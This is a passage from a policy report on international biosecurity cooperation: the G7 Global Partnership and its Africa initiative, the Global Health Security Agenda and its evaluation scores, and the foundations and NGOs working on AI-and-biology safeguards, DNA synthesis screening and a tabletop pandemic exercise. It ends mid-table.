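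The same freedom means that nobody can direct money to a gap that no member wants to fill. Heyes interviewed about 30 officials, and a few who ran national programmes told him that the Partnership did not influence their country's work at all, although it helped them learn what others were planning and avoid duplicating it. Another official worried that it might become "just an advocacy group rather than a coordination body". But one defended the lack of fixed contributions, arguing that potential members might stay away if they thought they had to pledge a set amount.

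It is also hard to find out what the spending has achieved. The G8 published collective annual reports from 2003 to 2010 and then stopped. Anyone who wants results now has to look through each member's own evaluations, which Smith called "a bit of a treasure hunt". However, Chatham House completed an independent evaluation of the whole Partnership in February 2026.

Even the total spending is uncertain. The Mulroney Institute, at a Canadian university, puts it at more than $25 billion since 2002. If members had already spent $22 billion by 2012, they have spent only about $3 billion since then, yet Smith valued the projects in the 2023 annex alone at $2 billion. Either the Mulroney figure is old, or the annex gives the full value of multi-year projects, or both.

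### From a need to a funded project

Members have long known that host countries cannot afford to run some laboratories. *Biological Preparedness and Resilience through Evolution and Innovation of Laboratories* (McDonald, 2025) gives a timeline of their response. Discussion of the problem began around 2010, and the Partnership made sustainable laboratories a priority in about 2012. The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) consulted on the subject later that decade. In 2022 and 2023, Canada and Britain paid Chatham House to run an initiative on biosafety and biosecurity in places with few resources. In Geneva in October 2025, McDonald, who heads the Global Health Security Fund, presented a design competition for better laboratories.

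About thirteen years after members agreed on the priority in 2012, they and their partners were still looking for a good design. The problem is difficult because a cheap building that safely contains dangerous germs may not yet exist, and no donor could have solved it just by paying sooner. But the 2012 agreement also did not bind any member to a deadline.

Once the Partnership began responding to disinformation, it moved much faster. Canada had learned how damaging false stories could be in 2011, after it promised to build a secure laboratory for human and animal health in Kyrgyzstan. Local campaigners called it the "lab of death" and accused Canada of developing biological weapons and planning to dump its own pathogens in the country. The Kyrgyz government cancelled the laboratory days before construction was due to start, and Canada eventually ended its cooperation with Kyrgyzstan.

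Smith admits that the Partnership was slow to react to such campaigns. After Russia's accusations against Ukraine in 2022, Canada spent about a year drafting a common approach. Members endorsed it at their Nagasaki meeting in November 2023, and the Canadian government approved the funding in late January 2024. Within days, officials were preparing to present the plan to the other members in Rome. Nongovernmental organisations were to do much of the work, and by July the initiative had published material on false claims about chemical weapons. Its researchers later produced the study of Russian stories in eight African countries.

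Usually, a member or partner raises a need, the members discuss it and perhaps endorse a plan, one or more governments fund it, and an outside organisation does the work and reports back. In this case, endorsement and funding together took less than three months, but twelve years passed after the loss in Kyrgyzstan before a member was willing to draft a plan and pay for it. Disinformation research is also much cheaper than a laboratory and doesn't need a host government's permission.

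### The biological programme

Global Partnership's *Biological Security* sets out five aims for members' biological projects:

- Secure dangerous biological materials and keep track of them.
- Prevent, prepare for, detect and disrupt the deliberate misuse of biological agents.
- Improve the ability of countries and international bodies to identify a biological attack quickly, confirm it and respond.
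- Strengthen the BWC and other rules against biological weapons.
- Promote safe and responsible conduct in the life sciences.

Almost any of the projects in Africa or Southeast Asia would fit under one of these headings, so the headings are more useful for sorting projects than for choosing between them. In November 2025, members endorsed a revised set of deliverables. In its closing message, Canada's presidency called the year's new strategies a "modernized roadmap" based on practical measures, but it did not explain which biological aims had changed (Global Partnership, 2025). Members also revised their chemical strategy that year and agreed on new deliverables for the cross-cutting sub-group.

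Members ran 344 projects in 158 countries in 2025 (Davenport, 2026, *France Announces Priorities for Global Partnership*). More than 100 dealt with biological threats, 56 with chemical threats, and nearly half with nuclear and radiological security, where Ukraine's nuclear plants were a priority. In 2024, members ran 424 projects in 159 countries, including 153 projects on biosecurity (Davenport, 2025, *Canada Announces Global Partnership Goals*).

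That drop of nearly a fifth in one year deserves attention, but a count of projects is a poor measure of effort. One entry may be a series of workshops and another the rebuilding of a nuclear site, and long projects appear in the annex year after year. The number of countries is also less impressive than it sounds, because a regional training course can probably add a dozen. Only 18 of the 31 members helped carry out projects in 2024, compared with 25 in 2023 by Smith's count, which is a better clue to how much members do.

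### The Africa initiative

The Signature Initiative to Mitigate Biological Threats in Africa, or SIMBA, is the largest test of whether members can work to a common plan. Smith traces it to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa in 2014 and 2015, which made about 29,000 people ill and killed 11,000. Health workers who tested for the virus left some 300,000 samples behind in the three worst-affected countries, including 80,000 in Sierra Leone. Smith argued that someone who wanted a weapon would need only one sample, though he did not say how many still contained live virus.

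Smith uses this case to explain why a group that exists to stop weapons spends money on public health. Past biological weapons programmes began with germs from natural outbreaks, so members wanted to control what happened to samples. They first tried what he calls "guns, gates and guards", but made little progress with African governments, which worried more about the next natural outbreak than about terrorists. Members therefore offered help with detecting and handling any dangerous disease, and built security into that work.

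This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that donors impose their own priorities. But the security part of it may be losing force, as Smith recognises, because new technology means that a weapons programme no longer has to start with a natural sample. Locking a freezer in Freetown does not stop someone who can make a virus from its published genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues modelled this kind of work in their trial of AI and beginners.

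Members spent two years planning the initiative, which they first discussed with African officials at an online conference in November 2020. A year later the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), Canada, Britain and South African representatives held another conference, which produced six guiding principles. Germany made the initiative a priority when it led the Partnership in 2022. Two more conferences that year, in Britain and South Africa, covered practical details. Members and African partners agreed on many of the first projects during 2022.

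Originally, four sub-groups, each with one chair from the Partnership and one from Africa, covered biosafety and biosecurity, national laws and institutions, disease surveillance, and non-proliferation. Those four subjects remain, but the Global Partnership's *Signature Initiative to Mitigate Biological Threats in Africa (SIMBA)* now lists only two working groups, one on biosecurity and surveillance and the other on non-proliferation and enforcement. Germany's Robert Koch Institute hosts a small coordination office. The Partnership describes its relationship with Africa CDC as an informal dialogue partnership, and an Africa CDC official serves as "friend of the chair" in the biological sub-group, which Portugal co-chairs.

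Global Partnership's *Ongoing Projects* describes nine projects that were under way from 2025. The table gives six of them.

| Project | Who pays | Who does the work | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health Security Partnership | Canada, United Kingdom | WHO, Africa CDC, Robert Koch Institute | Better disease surveillance in seven countries; second phase runs to 2028 |
| Regional biosafety centre | Canada | South Africa's National Institute for Communicable Diseases | A centre of expertise for southern Africa |
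| Biosafety and biosecurity degree | Canada | Masinde Muliro University in Kenya, with the IFBA | An undergraduate course with work placements |
| SIMBA Luso | Portugal, Canada, United Kingdom | University of Lisbon, a Portuguese army laboratory and others | Training materials and three workshops in Portuguese |
| Mobile laboratories in Tanzania | Finland | Finland's Centre for Military Medicine and Tanzania's veterinary laboratory agency | Safer veterinary laboratories and testing in remote areas |
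| Fellowships and grants | Italy | International Centre for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology | Training in detecting pathogens, and equipment |

The surveillance project, which equipped the laboratories in Rabat and Tunis, shows how members can share work without any one of them having to fund all of it or stay throughout. It began in 2023 in The Gambia, Mali, Morocco, Namibia, South Africa and Tunisia, and Rwanda joined for the second phase. Canada and Germany supported it at the start. Britain and Canada now fund it, and a German institute still does much of the work.

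Other work deals more directly with deliberate attacks. In May 2026 WOAH helped Kenya run an exercise in Mombasa that simulated a deliberate release of bird flu. Vets, public health staff, security agencies and county governments took part, and found weaknesses in areas including surveillance, laboratory diagnosis and emergency coordination (Global Partnership newsletter, July 2026). A month earlier, vets and police from nine African countries trained together in Dar es Salaam to investigate suspicious outbreaks and preserve evidence.

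It is harder to say how much of this would have happened anyway. Finland's project in Tanzania dates from 2014, six years before the first conference on the Africa initiative, and by 2024 it had already equipped and trained five veterinary laboratories. SIMBA gave this existing project a new label and perhaps better contacts. The surveillance project is more likely to have depended on the initiative, because it came out of the initiative's own planning and needed several institutions to work together.

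The initiative has no overall budget, and the Partnership's list of projects does not include their costs. The clearest figure is the $14 million, presumably in Canadian dollars, that Canada announced in November 2023 for biosecurity work in support of SIMBA. Two months earlier, Canada had committed $12.6 million to address biological and nuclear threats in Southeast Asia. Canada also pays for six of the nine African projects on the list, alone or with others, while the United States appears in only one, the effort to bring more African states into the BWC. The Partnership warns that the list is incomplete, so it may understate what other members do. Even so, a change of government or a tight budget in Canada could seriously damage the initiative.

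### Three presidencies

Smith says that members expect "a bit of a reset" each time Canada takes the chair, as it did in 2010, 2018 and 2025. In 2025 members updated the Kananaskis principles and guidelines and adopted a strategy on new technologies, including AI. Each new presidency brings in different officials with different priorities, so a project that one chair has promoted may lose its sponsor in January. To limit this disruption, Canada set up a Coordination Unit to carry work over from one year to the next. It also improved the portal so that members could match needs with donors more easily.

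France took over in January 2026 with plans that mostly concerned the organisation itself. In its opening statement (Global Partnership (2026)), it promised to strengthen how the Partnership runs, starting with the findings of the Chatham House evaluation. It also wanted to approach new countries, possibly as members, and to make the work better known. These plans are sensible after a year of new strategies, but none of them provides laboratories or trained inspectors. Members met in Paris from 11 to 13 February and discussed emerging risks and future funding, according to the ISTC (2026), a science centre formerly based in Moscow.

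The Global Partnership showed less public activity in the second half of the year. The July newsletter on Africa reported plenty of activity in the field, and the next full session was due in November. As of 25 November, the Partnership's *What's New* page had no account of the session, and the latest dated document there was from June. The Partnership had not announced any new members either.

The United States chairs the G7 in 2027, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7*, and the G7 chair also leads the Partnership. A chair can change how the group works. When the United States led it in 2012, American officials opened every discussion to all the partner countries, which had previously met together only once a year. Next year's chair will have similar freedom. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto expects the Trump administration to have considerable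 authority over the G7's agenda and format, and sees other leaders as increasingly willing to bend established practice to keep the United States involved. That could leave the Partnership with a chair that has little interest in biological work abroad. The other 30 members could still carry on with their own projects, since the chair does not control their money.

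## How does the Global Health Security Agenda work?

The Global Health Security Agenda (GHSA) grew out of most governments' failure to comply with a public health law, the International Health Regulations. The Regulations bind 196 countries, according to the GHSA, and require each to detect and report outbreaks quickly and respond without needless disruption to trade and travel. WHO members adopted the current version in 2005, after the SARS epidemic, and had until June 2012 to put the necessary laboratories, staff and surveillance in place. Most missed the deadline, and many asked for more time. The Regulations carry no penalty for being late. Governments also graded their own progress, so outsiders could not easily tell which countries were ready.

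The United States and a group of partners launched the GHSA in February 2014. A month later, Guinea reported the start of the West African Ebola outbreak, which gave the new initiative an urgency that missed deadlines had not. The GHSA has published different counts of its founding members. Its framework for 2019 to 2024 gives nearly 30 countries and international organisations (GHSA, 2018), while its website gives 14 members. *APP3 Key Messages & FAQs*, also from the GHSA, puts the later membership at 71 countries and 12 organisations.

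Joining creates no new legal duties, although the Regulations still bind member countries. The GHSA describes itself in the framework as "a political driver", which is fair. The WHO works mainly with health ministries, but the people who guard pathogen stores, deal with sick cattle or approve budgets usually work in other ministries. The GHSA tries to involve those ministries, and presidents and prime ministers if it can. It also supports the BWC and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups.

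### Who runs it

A steering group of about 15 members sets priorities. Permanent members serve for a whole five-year phase and rotating members for two years, and one country chairs the group each year. The WHO, WOAH and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization advise the group.

The steering group seeks consensus, as BWC members do, but far fewer participants can block a decision. Before deciding a question that affects the GHSA's direction, the group emails the proposal to all GHSA members and gives them at least three weeks to comment. If a steering group member misses two meetings in a row and ignores the chair's messages for more than two months, the others can agree to replace it. The BWC could benefit from some of these rules. But consensus is easier to reach here, as in the Global Partnership, because the group cannot tell any country to spend money or change a law.

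For its first five years, the GHSA had no secretariat. Officials in the chairing country did the paperwork, and records and contacts tended to get lost when the chair changed. In 2018, the GHSA addressed this by creating a small secretariat that members would staff voluntarily. Three committees now help it with publicity, progress towards targets, and coordination of the working groups (GHSA, *Committees*). The steering group can also set up temporary task forces, such as the current one for research and development. All of this depends on governments lending people who have other jobs. Ravelo (2021), in *The future of the Global Health Security Agenda*, reported that many of these volunteers were badly stretched during COVID-19, when their work mattered most.

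Ministers were supposed to meet in 2019, 2021 and 2023, but that timetable slipped. Thailand hosted a ministerial meeting in November 2020, according to *Health Care*, a page from Pakistan's National Institute of Health, and South Korea hosted another in November 2022. Asia Business Daily's *Korea, a Key Player in Global Health Security* reports that 27 countries, 10 international organisations and 20 embassies sent representatives to Seoul. The ministers there supported a third phase, from January 2024 through December 2028, in GHSA's *The New Seoul Declaration on the Global Health Security Agenda* (2022). The absence of some members did not hold up the extension, but the extension did not commit anyone to fund those five years.

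Nongovernmental groups can be full members, which is unusual in arms control, where they can normally speak at meetings but not take part in decisions. Many belong through coalitions: the GHSA Consortium for nongovernmental organisations, the Private Sector Roundtable for companies, and a network for students and people early in their careers. These groups can sit on the steering group and help lead working groups, but only a country can serve as chair.

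GHSA expects new members to make a specific commitment. A government might agree to publish an evaluation of its health system, train laboratory staff in a neighbouring country or lead a working group. According to GHSA's *Commitments to Deliver Change*, the steering group reviews each commitment before publication and encourages members to report on their progress. Apart from this reporting, GHSA has no way to enforce the commitments.

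### The biosafety and biosecurity group

Most of the technical exchange takes place in the action packages, working groups that each cover one subject. Members agreed on eleven of them in 2014. By 2018 some had "become dormant", according to the framework, and the GHSA invited members to propose again the ones they wanted to keep. There are now nine, on subjects ranging from immunisation and antibiotic resistance to the laws a country needs in an emergency. Each group decides what to work on and how often to meet.

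The action package on biosafety and biosecurity is called Prevent-3, or APP3. In the 2018–2024 period, the Netherlands led it first, followed by Portugal, the Caribbean Public Health Agency in 2021, and Uganda with Africa CDC in 2022. The United States and the GHSA Consortium led it together in 2023 and 2024.

GHSA's *2023 Action Plan* (2023) lists 34 participating countries, including India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine but not China or Russia. The BWC's support office, INTERPOL and more than a dozen nongovernmental bodies also take part. Two Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) staff members handled the coordination.

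Under the plan, members had three aims for the year: to encourage military and civilian bodies to work together on biosafety and biosecurity, to make people more aware of the risks from new technologies, and to involve more people from poorer countries. Each aim had its own working group, which was to arrange an event such as a workshop or practice exercise, write something, suggest speakers for the monthly meetings, and report at the end of the year. A group with no budget could realistically do these things, but they don't include physical security measures such as putting locks on freezers, and a group could complete them all without making any country safer.

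Prevent-3's outputs match that plan. It has issued several statements, including one on AI in 2024, and keeps a shared library of guidance, training and fellowships. Some of the library is practical, such as a French-language biosecurity resource and a mobile app on how different countries regulate laboratories. GHSA's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Action Package Prevent-3 (APP3)* quotes Anthony Ahumibe of the Nigeria Centre for Disease Control as saying that members learn what has worked elsewhere and so become aware of their own gaps. This benefit is modest but believable, particularly for an official who may be one of only a few people in the country working on the subject.

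Prevent-3 also tries to match countries that want help with donors looking for projects. The Global Partnership does the same, and Prevent-3 suggests working with the Partnership's biological sub-group on this. The arrangement makes sense if Prevent-3 identifies what countries need and the Partnership's members fund it. A request from Ghana or Bangladesh, which belong to Prevent-3 but not to the Partnership, could then reach Canada or Britain. Without that connection, a small health ministry must deal with two matching services, neither of which guarantees funding.

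### How a country gets its score

The GHSA's most useful contribution is probably the Joint External Evaluation (JEE), a voluntary review of a country's ability to prevent, detect and respond to health threats. GHSA members helped develop the idea of having outsiders check a government's self-assessment, and the WHO now runs the reviews.

A government asks for an evaluation and first scores itself, with officials from several ministries answering a standard set of questions. A team of foreign experts then visits for about a week to review the answers and see some of the laboratories, clinics and border posts. The two sides discuss the evidence until they agree on a score for each indicator. The visit makes it harder for the government to claim capacities it lacks, but the government still has a say in its scores. The WHO then publishes a report with the scores and recommendations on what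 to fix first.

Scores run from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (capacity the country can sustain), with 4 meaning "demonstrated capacity". Biosafety and biosecurity is one of 19 technical areas and has two indicators. One measures whether the government has a system that covers human, animal and agricultural laboratories, and the other measures training and everyday practice in them. GHSA's *Key Messages from the Global Health Security Agenda Action Package Prevent-3* describes the ideal as a country that knows which dangerous pathogens it holds, keeps them in as few places as possible, and has suitable laws and licences for the laboratories that use them.

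The GHSA averages the indicators in each area. A country that scores 4 for its national system but 3 for training averages 3.5, so biosafety and biosecurity does not yet count as an area of demonstrated capacity. A good training programme could change that, and a donor could fund one fairly cheaply. If the national system had the lower score instead, the country might need a new law and several ministries willing to enforce it.

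Countries had completed 113 evaluations by June 2021, according to Ravelo. The United States had scored well before COVID-19 but then suffered one of the highest death rates, so a good score does not prove that a country will respond well. The evaluations are more useful for identifying what a country needs to fix. The WHO encourages countries to turn the results into a national action plan for health security, which gives each task a cost. If hospitals still report infections on paper, for example, the plan should include an electronic system and its price. Some countries have struggled to get any further. Many people expected the GHSA to help find money once an evaluation had identified the gaps, but it has no fund of its own, so each government has to look for a donor or pay from its own budget.

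Laos, where Canada paid for a biosafety office, shows how the scores might guide that search. The GHSA lists Laos at 4 or higher in three areas, two short of the five its target requires. Laos is at 3 in four more: the national laboratory system, health services, infection control and communication with the public about risks. It could meet the target by raising any two of these by one level. A costed plan would set out the work needed, perhaps better transport for samples or training for hospital staff. The Lao government could then approach individual donors or apply to the Pandemic Fund, which the G20 countries helped set up in 2022 to pay for this kind of work in poorer countries.

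The GHSA's table gives only scores. It does not record whether Laos has costed the work or found the money, so it cannot show where a country has got stuck. Laos is one level away from the target in four areas, but biosafety and biosecurity is not one of them. Canada's project may have improved safety at one research institute, and its training may have helped the country's laboratories more widely, but a donor interested only in the target would have done better to spend its money on those four areas.

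The same is true of nearly every country close to the target. The GHSA lists 18 of them, and Tajikistan is the only one where biosafety and biosecurity is one level short of 4. In the other 17, it has either reached 4 or is still below 3. A country can meet the target with any five areas, so it can do so even if its pathogen collection is poorly guarded. That is reasonable for an initiative concerned with all infectious disease, but it makes the number of countries that meet the target a poor guide to security against deliberate misuse.

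### A target missed and carried forward

In its second phase, the GHSA aimed for more than 100 countries to have completed an evaluation, made plans, found resources and begun the work by 2024. It also aimed for these countries to reach demonstrated capacity, or a comparable level, in at least five technical areas.

More than 100 countries completed an evaluation, but only 58 had reached a score of 4 in five areas by 2023, up from 32 in 2017. The GHSA does not appear to have published a count for the end of 2024, but it almost certainly missed its target of 100 countries. Another 42 would have had to qualify in a single year, after only 26 had done so in the previous six. The GHSA kept the same goal for 2028. At the earlier pace of a little over four countries a year, the number would reach about 80 by then. Pakistan, which chaired the steering group in 2023 according to the Pakistani newspaper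 Dawn, is still short, with three areas at 4 or higher.

Even the figure of 58 is less reliable than it looks. A country's starting score comes from its first external evaluation, but the GHSA then updates 16 of the 19 areas, including biosafety and biosecurity, from governments' annual self-reports. These reports use a 100-point scale, which the GHSA converts to the five-point one. For the other three areas, it uses NTI's Global Health Security Index, an outside ranking. The evaluation was meant to reduce reliance on self-reporting, but a government can still raise its score in most areas by rating itself higher the following year.

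Changes in the questions also affect the count. The number of successful countries fell between 2020 and 2021, and the GHSA thinks the likely reason is a new edition of the evaluation with different indicators. It acknowledges these weaknesses and says the method is "not intended to be a rigorous analysis". Annual evaluations by foreign experts would be more reliable, but they would cost far more and take up the time of the officials who are supposed to fix the problems.

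### Its condition in late 2026

The GHSA's third phase formally runs until 31 December 2028. Its basic purpose is still to help countries meet the Regulations.

The GHSA shows few public signs of activity. The latest steering group meeting with a public agenda seems to be a two-hour online session on 26 June 2025, chaired by Ethiopia. The first agenda item after the welcome was "Re-energizing GHSA 2028" (GHSA, 2025), which suggests that members thought the initiative had lost momentum. They were also due to choose steering group members and review the year's work plans for all nine action packages. It is not clear who has chaired the GHSA in 2026 or whether the steering group has met this year.

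Other public material is even older. In August 2026, the newest newsletter on the GHSA home page was from September 2023. Prevent-3's page still lists objectives for 2023 and 2024, and names its chairs as the GHSA Consortium and "Country TBD". The GHSA (2025) form for recruiting 2025 volunteers describes the rules for steering group members as "under development", although the third phase had begun a year earlier. The 2018 framework had scheduled ministerial meetings for particular years, but they were now to take place "if needed and appropriate".

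None of this proves that the work has stopped. The steering group meets in private, the action packages can carry on by email and video call, and volunteers with little time may reasonably neglect a website. But the GHSA exists largely to draw political attention to health security, so its low profile matters more than it would for a programme that builds laboratories. The ministers in Seoul wanted an external evaluation of the GHSA, with results published in 2026. They also welcomed a South Korean proposal for a coordination office, which could give the working groups some of the steady support they have lacked.

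It is also unclear whether the United States still takes part. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) last reviewed its public account of the initiative, *Global Health Security Agenda*, in November 2024, two months before the change of administration. It says that one HHS office plays "a central role" in running the GHSA and contributes significantly to its technical work. At the time, the United States was completing its term as co-chair of Prevent-3, and the group's website does not name a successor.

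## What do foundations and nongovernmental groups add?

Some of the GHSA's borrowed staff have come from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), one of a few nongovernmental groups that are active throughout this field. Their money often comes from an even smaller number of private funders.

### The organisations and their money

NTI, based in Washington, has worked on both biological and nuclear threats since its founding in 2001. Its biological programme arranges meetings, ranks countries by their health security, and has started a new organisation when it found no existing one to do a job. It also tries to connect government-run groups. *Global Biosecurity Dialogue*, an NTI slide presentation from about 2019, proposed that NTI, alongside the Global Partnership and the GHSA's biosecurity group, Prevent-3, bring countries together once or twice a year to get work on known gaps funded. For a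 conference in Kuala Lumpur in June 2026, NTI put Trevor Smith of Global Affairs Canada on a panel with speakers from Africa CDC and a vaccine funder (NTI, 2026).

That funder, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), is based in Oslo and pays for vaccine development with money from governments and foundations. It works on a much larger scale than the others. The development news site Devex reports that CEPI is seeking $2.5 billion to address health threats, including ones that AI makes possible.

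The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), in Geneva, helps makers of synthetic DNA check their orders and customers. According to the online reference site Longterm Wiki, it has about 10 staff and started with a $3 million grant from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving. The International Federation of Biosafety Associations (IFBA) links national associations of laboratory safety professionals. Governments provide some of its funding. Under Global Affairs Canada's *Biothreat Reduction through Capacity Building for Sustainable and Inclusive Biosecurity* (2026), Canada is giving it C$1.83 million between February 2026 and May 2028 to improve a university training programme and make the profession more diverse.

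Two private funders matter most for the work on AI. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has received most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Sentinel Bio is newer and works only on biosecurity. CEPI's *International Bio Funders Compact to Integrate Biosecurity into Life Science Research Funding* (2024) announced that Sentinel Bio, NTI, CEPI and the Global Health Security Fund had become the founding signatories of the Bio Funders Compact in June 2024. Signatories agree to consider biosecurity when they decide which life science research to support. The compact fills a gap, because government rules on dangerous research often apply only to research the government funds. NTI's *Biological Research Funders Prioritize Stronger Biosecurity and Biosafety Practices* (2025) describes a second meeting of private funders on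 the subject in May 2025, shortly after a US executive order called for better oversight of dangerous research.

Apart from CEPI's, these sums are small. The US defence act for 2024 allowed about $228 million for biological threat reduction, 76 times the grant that launched IBBIS. Foundations with budgets this size cannot take over equipping laboratories in dozens of countries, but they can pay for research, meetings, software and the first few years of a new organisation.

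### Paying for work that governments have not taken up

Safeguards for biological design tools are a good example. Academic developers often publish a tool's code, training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone with enough computing power can then run the tool, alter it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw it.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), published by NTI with funding from Sentinel Bio, proposes a way for developers to decide who should get access to which tools. Carter and Butchello interviewed developers, funders and other experts, and tested a draft at an online workshop in September 2025. The framework sorts tools into four levels of risk. Developers would release only the lowest-risk tools openly, and users of the rest would have to show a legitimate purpose. A developer could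 apply a looser check to people who use a tool through an online connection, because the developer keeps the model and can monitor its use.

CEPI is now building similar tiers into its Pandemic Preparedness Engine. The engine will use AI agents, which can plan and carry out a series of tasks, to speed up vaccine development from the first outbreak data to the application for approval. Carter and Olsen report in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine* that CEPI found no established best practices for biosecurity in biological AI tools when it started. It has worked with Sentinel Bio on the safeguards and brought in RAND, an American research organisation, to work out how someone might misuse the system. At a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026, participants warned that the test for a trusted user must take account of local circumstances. For example, a rule that requires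 an email address from a famous university could shut out a competent public health laboratory in a poor country.

Technical development of the engine has only just begun, so nobody knows whether the tiers will stop someone determined to misuse it or keep out too many honest scientists. CEPI can impose the tiers only on its own platform. But if a government decides next year to regulate these tools, its officials will have a detailed proposal to start from, and perhaps some experience of using it.

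### How IBBIS went from proposal to organisation

IBBIS grew out of a gap in the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Companies could check whether an order matched a dangerous pathogen, but checking cost money and most countries did not legally require it. In 2020, *Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction*, a report by NTI and the World Economic Forum, recommended a shared international system that would be cheaper and more consistent than screening under the existing voluntary guidelines.

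NTI then looked for an organisation to run it. In September 2020 its chief executive, the former US energy secretary Ernest Moniz, held a meeting on the lack of any international body whose main job was to reduce the risks of biotechnology. By May 2021, more than 15 experts from international organisations, universities, philanthropy and industry were advising NTI on how to structure and govern one. NTI planned to launch it in late 2022, but it was not launched until February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference. The new body, IBBIS, registered as an independent Swiss foundation that June.

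NTI had already spent years working with technical experts on the Common Mechanism, free software for checking DNA orders, which IBBIS released in May 2024. Wheeler (2024) explains in *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that the designers wanted to remove the main obstacles to checking, such as the cost of developing software and the difficulty of fitting it into a company's routine.

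IBBIS cannot make companies use the software, so it also works with bodies that have more authority, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards institutes. Peresson (2025) points out in *Taking Stock of the biosecurity landscape*, a presentation for IBBIS, that ISO already had a standard on making synthetic genes, but it gave few details on how to screen orders and covered only double-stranded DNA. At the time, IBBIS was writing extra guidance and holding international workshops to build agreement.

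In June 2026 ISO registered a proposal for a new standard that would supply much of the missing detail. It would extend to single-stranded DNA, RNA and the machines that let laboratories print their own DNA, and it would cover checks on what a sequence does. Those checks matter because an AI tool can design a harmful sequence that resembles nothing on a list of known dangers. ISO (2026) does not mention IBBIS, so it is hard to say how much credit IBBIS deserves. The project is at the first stage of ISO's process, and the finished standard would create no legal obligations.

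The launch came nearly three and a half years after Moniz's meeting, even though no government had a veto. Starting an organisation requires money, staff, a director and an agreed purpose. Work on the software went faster because a technical group could develop it before the organisation existed.

### Meetings that governments find difficult

Officials from rival countries may need permission to meet, and anything they say can sound like a commitment. Foundations and research institutes can invite people who speak only for themselves, in meetings that diplomats call track II dialogues. One such dialogue, on military AI, includes retired generals, diplomats and company staff from the United States, China, Russia and ten other countries. In May 2024 it set up a group on AI and biology (AIxBio), which met in Thailand, in the United States and online. INHR/CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments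 on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* came out of this dialogue. Most participants in track II dialogues have no authority to make agreements, which makes the meetings easier to hold but limits what they can achieve.

NTI's main effort of this kind is the AIxBio Global Forum, which first met in 2024. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* describes it as a group of more than 25 industry leaders and biosecurity experts. The 19 who chose to be listed publicly include people from Google DeepMind, the DNA maker Twist Bioscience, CEPI, IBBIS, Sentinel Bio, Tianjin University, and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. Others come from Nigeria, India, Singapore and Jordan. NTI says policymakers take part too, but nearly everyone on the public list works for a company, university, charity or research institute.

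Technical working groups do most of the Forum's detailed work. Two groups, one on safeguards for design tools and the other on spotting and measuring risks, brought together more than 50 experts in autumn 2024. Teran, an NTI consultant who reported on the meetings, describes a project to agree on what information a design tool should attach to its output. A DNA company receiving an order could then see more about how the customer designed the sequence and what they might intend to do with it.

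The group on measuring risks also reviews a regular survey of new technology, for which NTI consults 10 to 20 experts. The spring 2026 edition, *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), shows how hard it is to keep such a survey current. Experts interviewed up to 1 April described steady refinement. Anthropic then announced Claude Mythos Preview on 8 April and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, so NTI added a section on "step-changes" before publishing the survey in May. The experts also complained that the field had produced many test results without first deciding how much risk was acceptable. Outsiders later made a similar complaint about Anthropic's CB-2 threshold.

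In August 2026, NTI and Concordia AI started another working group for people in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States who test AI models for dangerous biological abilities. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) explains why they need to compare methods. Two teams can get different scores for the same model because one set its reasoning effort to "high" and the other to "max", and they may not report the setting. A government that read only the scores might think one model was more dangerous than another when the difference came from the test.

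The group plans to write a common reporting form, agree on terms, and have its members apply the same finding to the same decision to see where they disagree. It will not test or certify any model. Members may discuss only information that is already lawfully public. This restriction should reassure companies and governments that nobody is handing secrets to a rival, but it also rules out the most useful exchange, in which an American and a Chinese laboratory would compare worrying results that neither had published.

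### The 2025 statement

The Forum's most prominent product is NTI's July 2025 *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences*. It warns that AI could help more people cause harm with biology, make the worst attacks more damaging, and weaken defences such as the screening of DNA orders. It also says that within the next few years, without enough safeguards, someone might be able to use AI to design a pathogen worse than any in nature.

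The list of signatories has grown to 43 and includes the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, the geneticist George Church and the former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark. Four signatories work at Chinese institutions and one works at Anthropic, though all signed as individuals.

The statement expresses alarm but asks for very little. It calls on governments, companies, universities, funders and civil society to "work together" on safeguards and rules, but sets no deadline and assigns no specific tasks. NTI made its own, more specific requests in *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*. It asked governments and private funders to pay for research on safeguards, life science funders to consider safety when awarding grants, and governments to promote the best methods through guidelines, regulation and financial incentives. The statement's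 vague wording probably made it easier to get signatures from several countries, but it also makes it easy to endorse the statement without acting on it.

NTI presented the statement to BWC members at a side event in Geneva, advertised as *A Call to Action* (2025). No government or AI company appears to have replied publicly or promised any action because of it.

### A fictional pandemic in Munich

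Five months before the statement, NTI and the Munich Security Conference tried to make the danger more vivid by inviting 14 senior figures to a tabletop exercise, in which participants discuss how they would handle an imaginary crisis as it unfolds. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise, which Open Philanthropy funded.

The story begins in July 2026 with an unusual outbreak in several cities in the fictional country of Ankovia. The virus can paralyse people and stop their breathing, and it shows signs of genetic engineering. A month later, investigators trace it to KILL-9, an extremist group with trained virologists. The group had posed as a biotechnology start-up to buy materials and had used AI design tools. By August 2027, the virus has infected more than 850 million people and killed 60 million. Participants then act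 as a commission that must recommend how to prevent another attack.

They considered six kinds of measure to prevent the misuse of design tools:

| Measure | What participants thought |
|---|---|
| Managed access, which limits powerful tools to users who meet set criteria | The most promising, and feasible without much harm to science |
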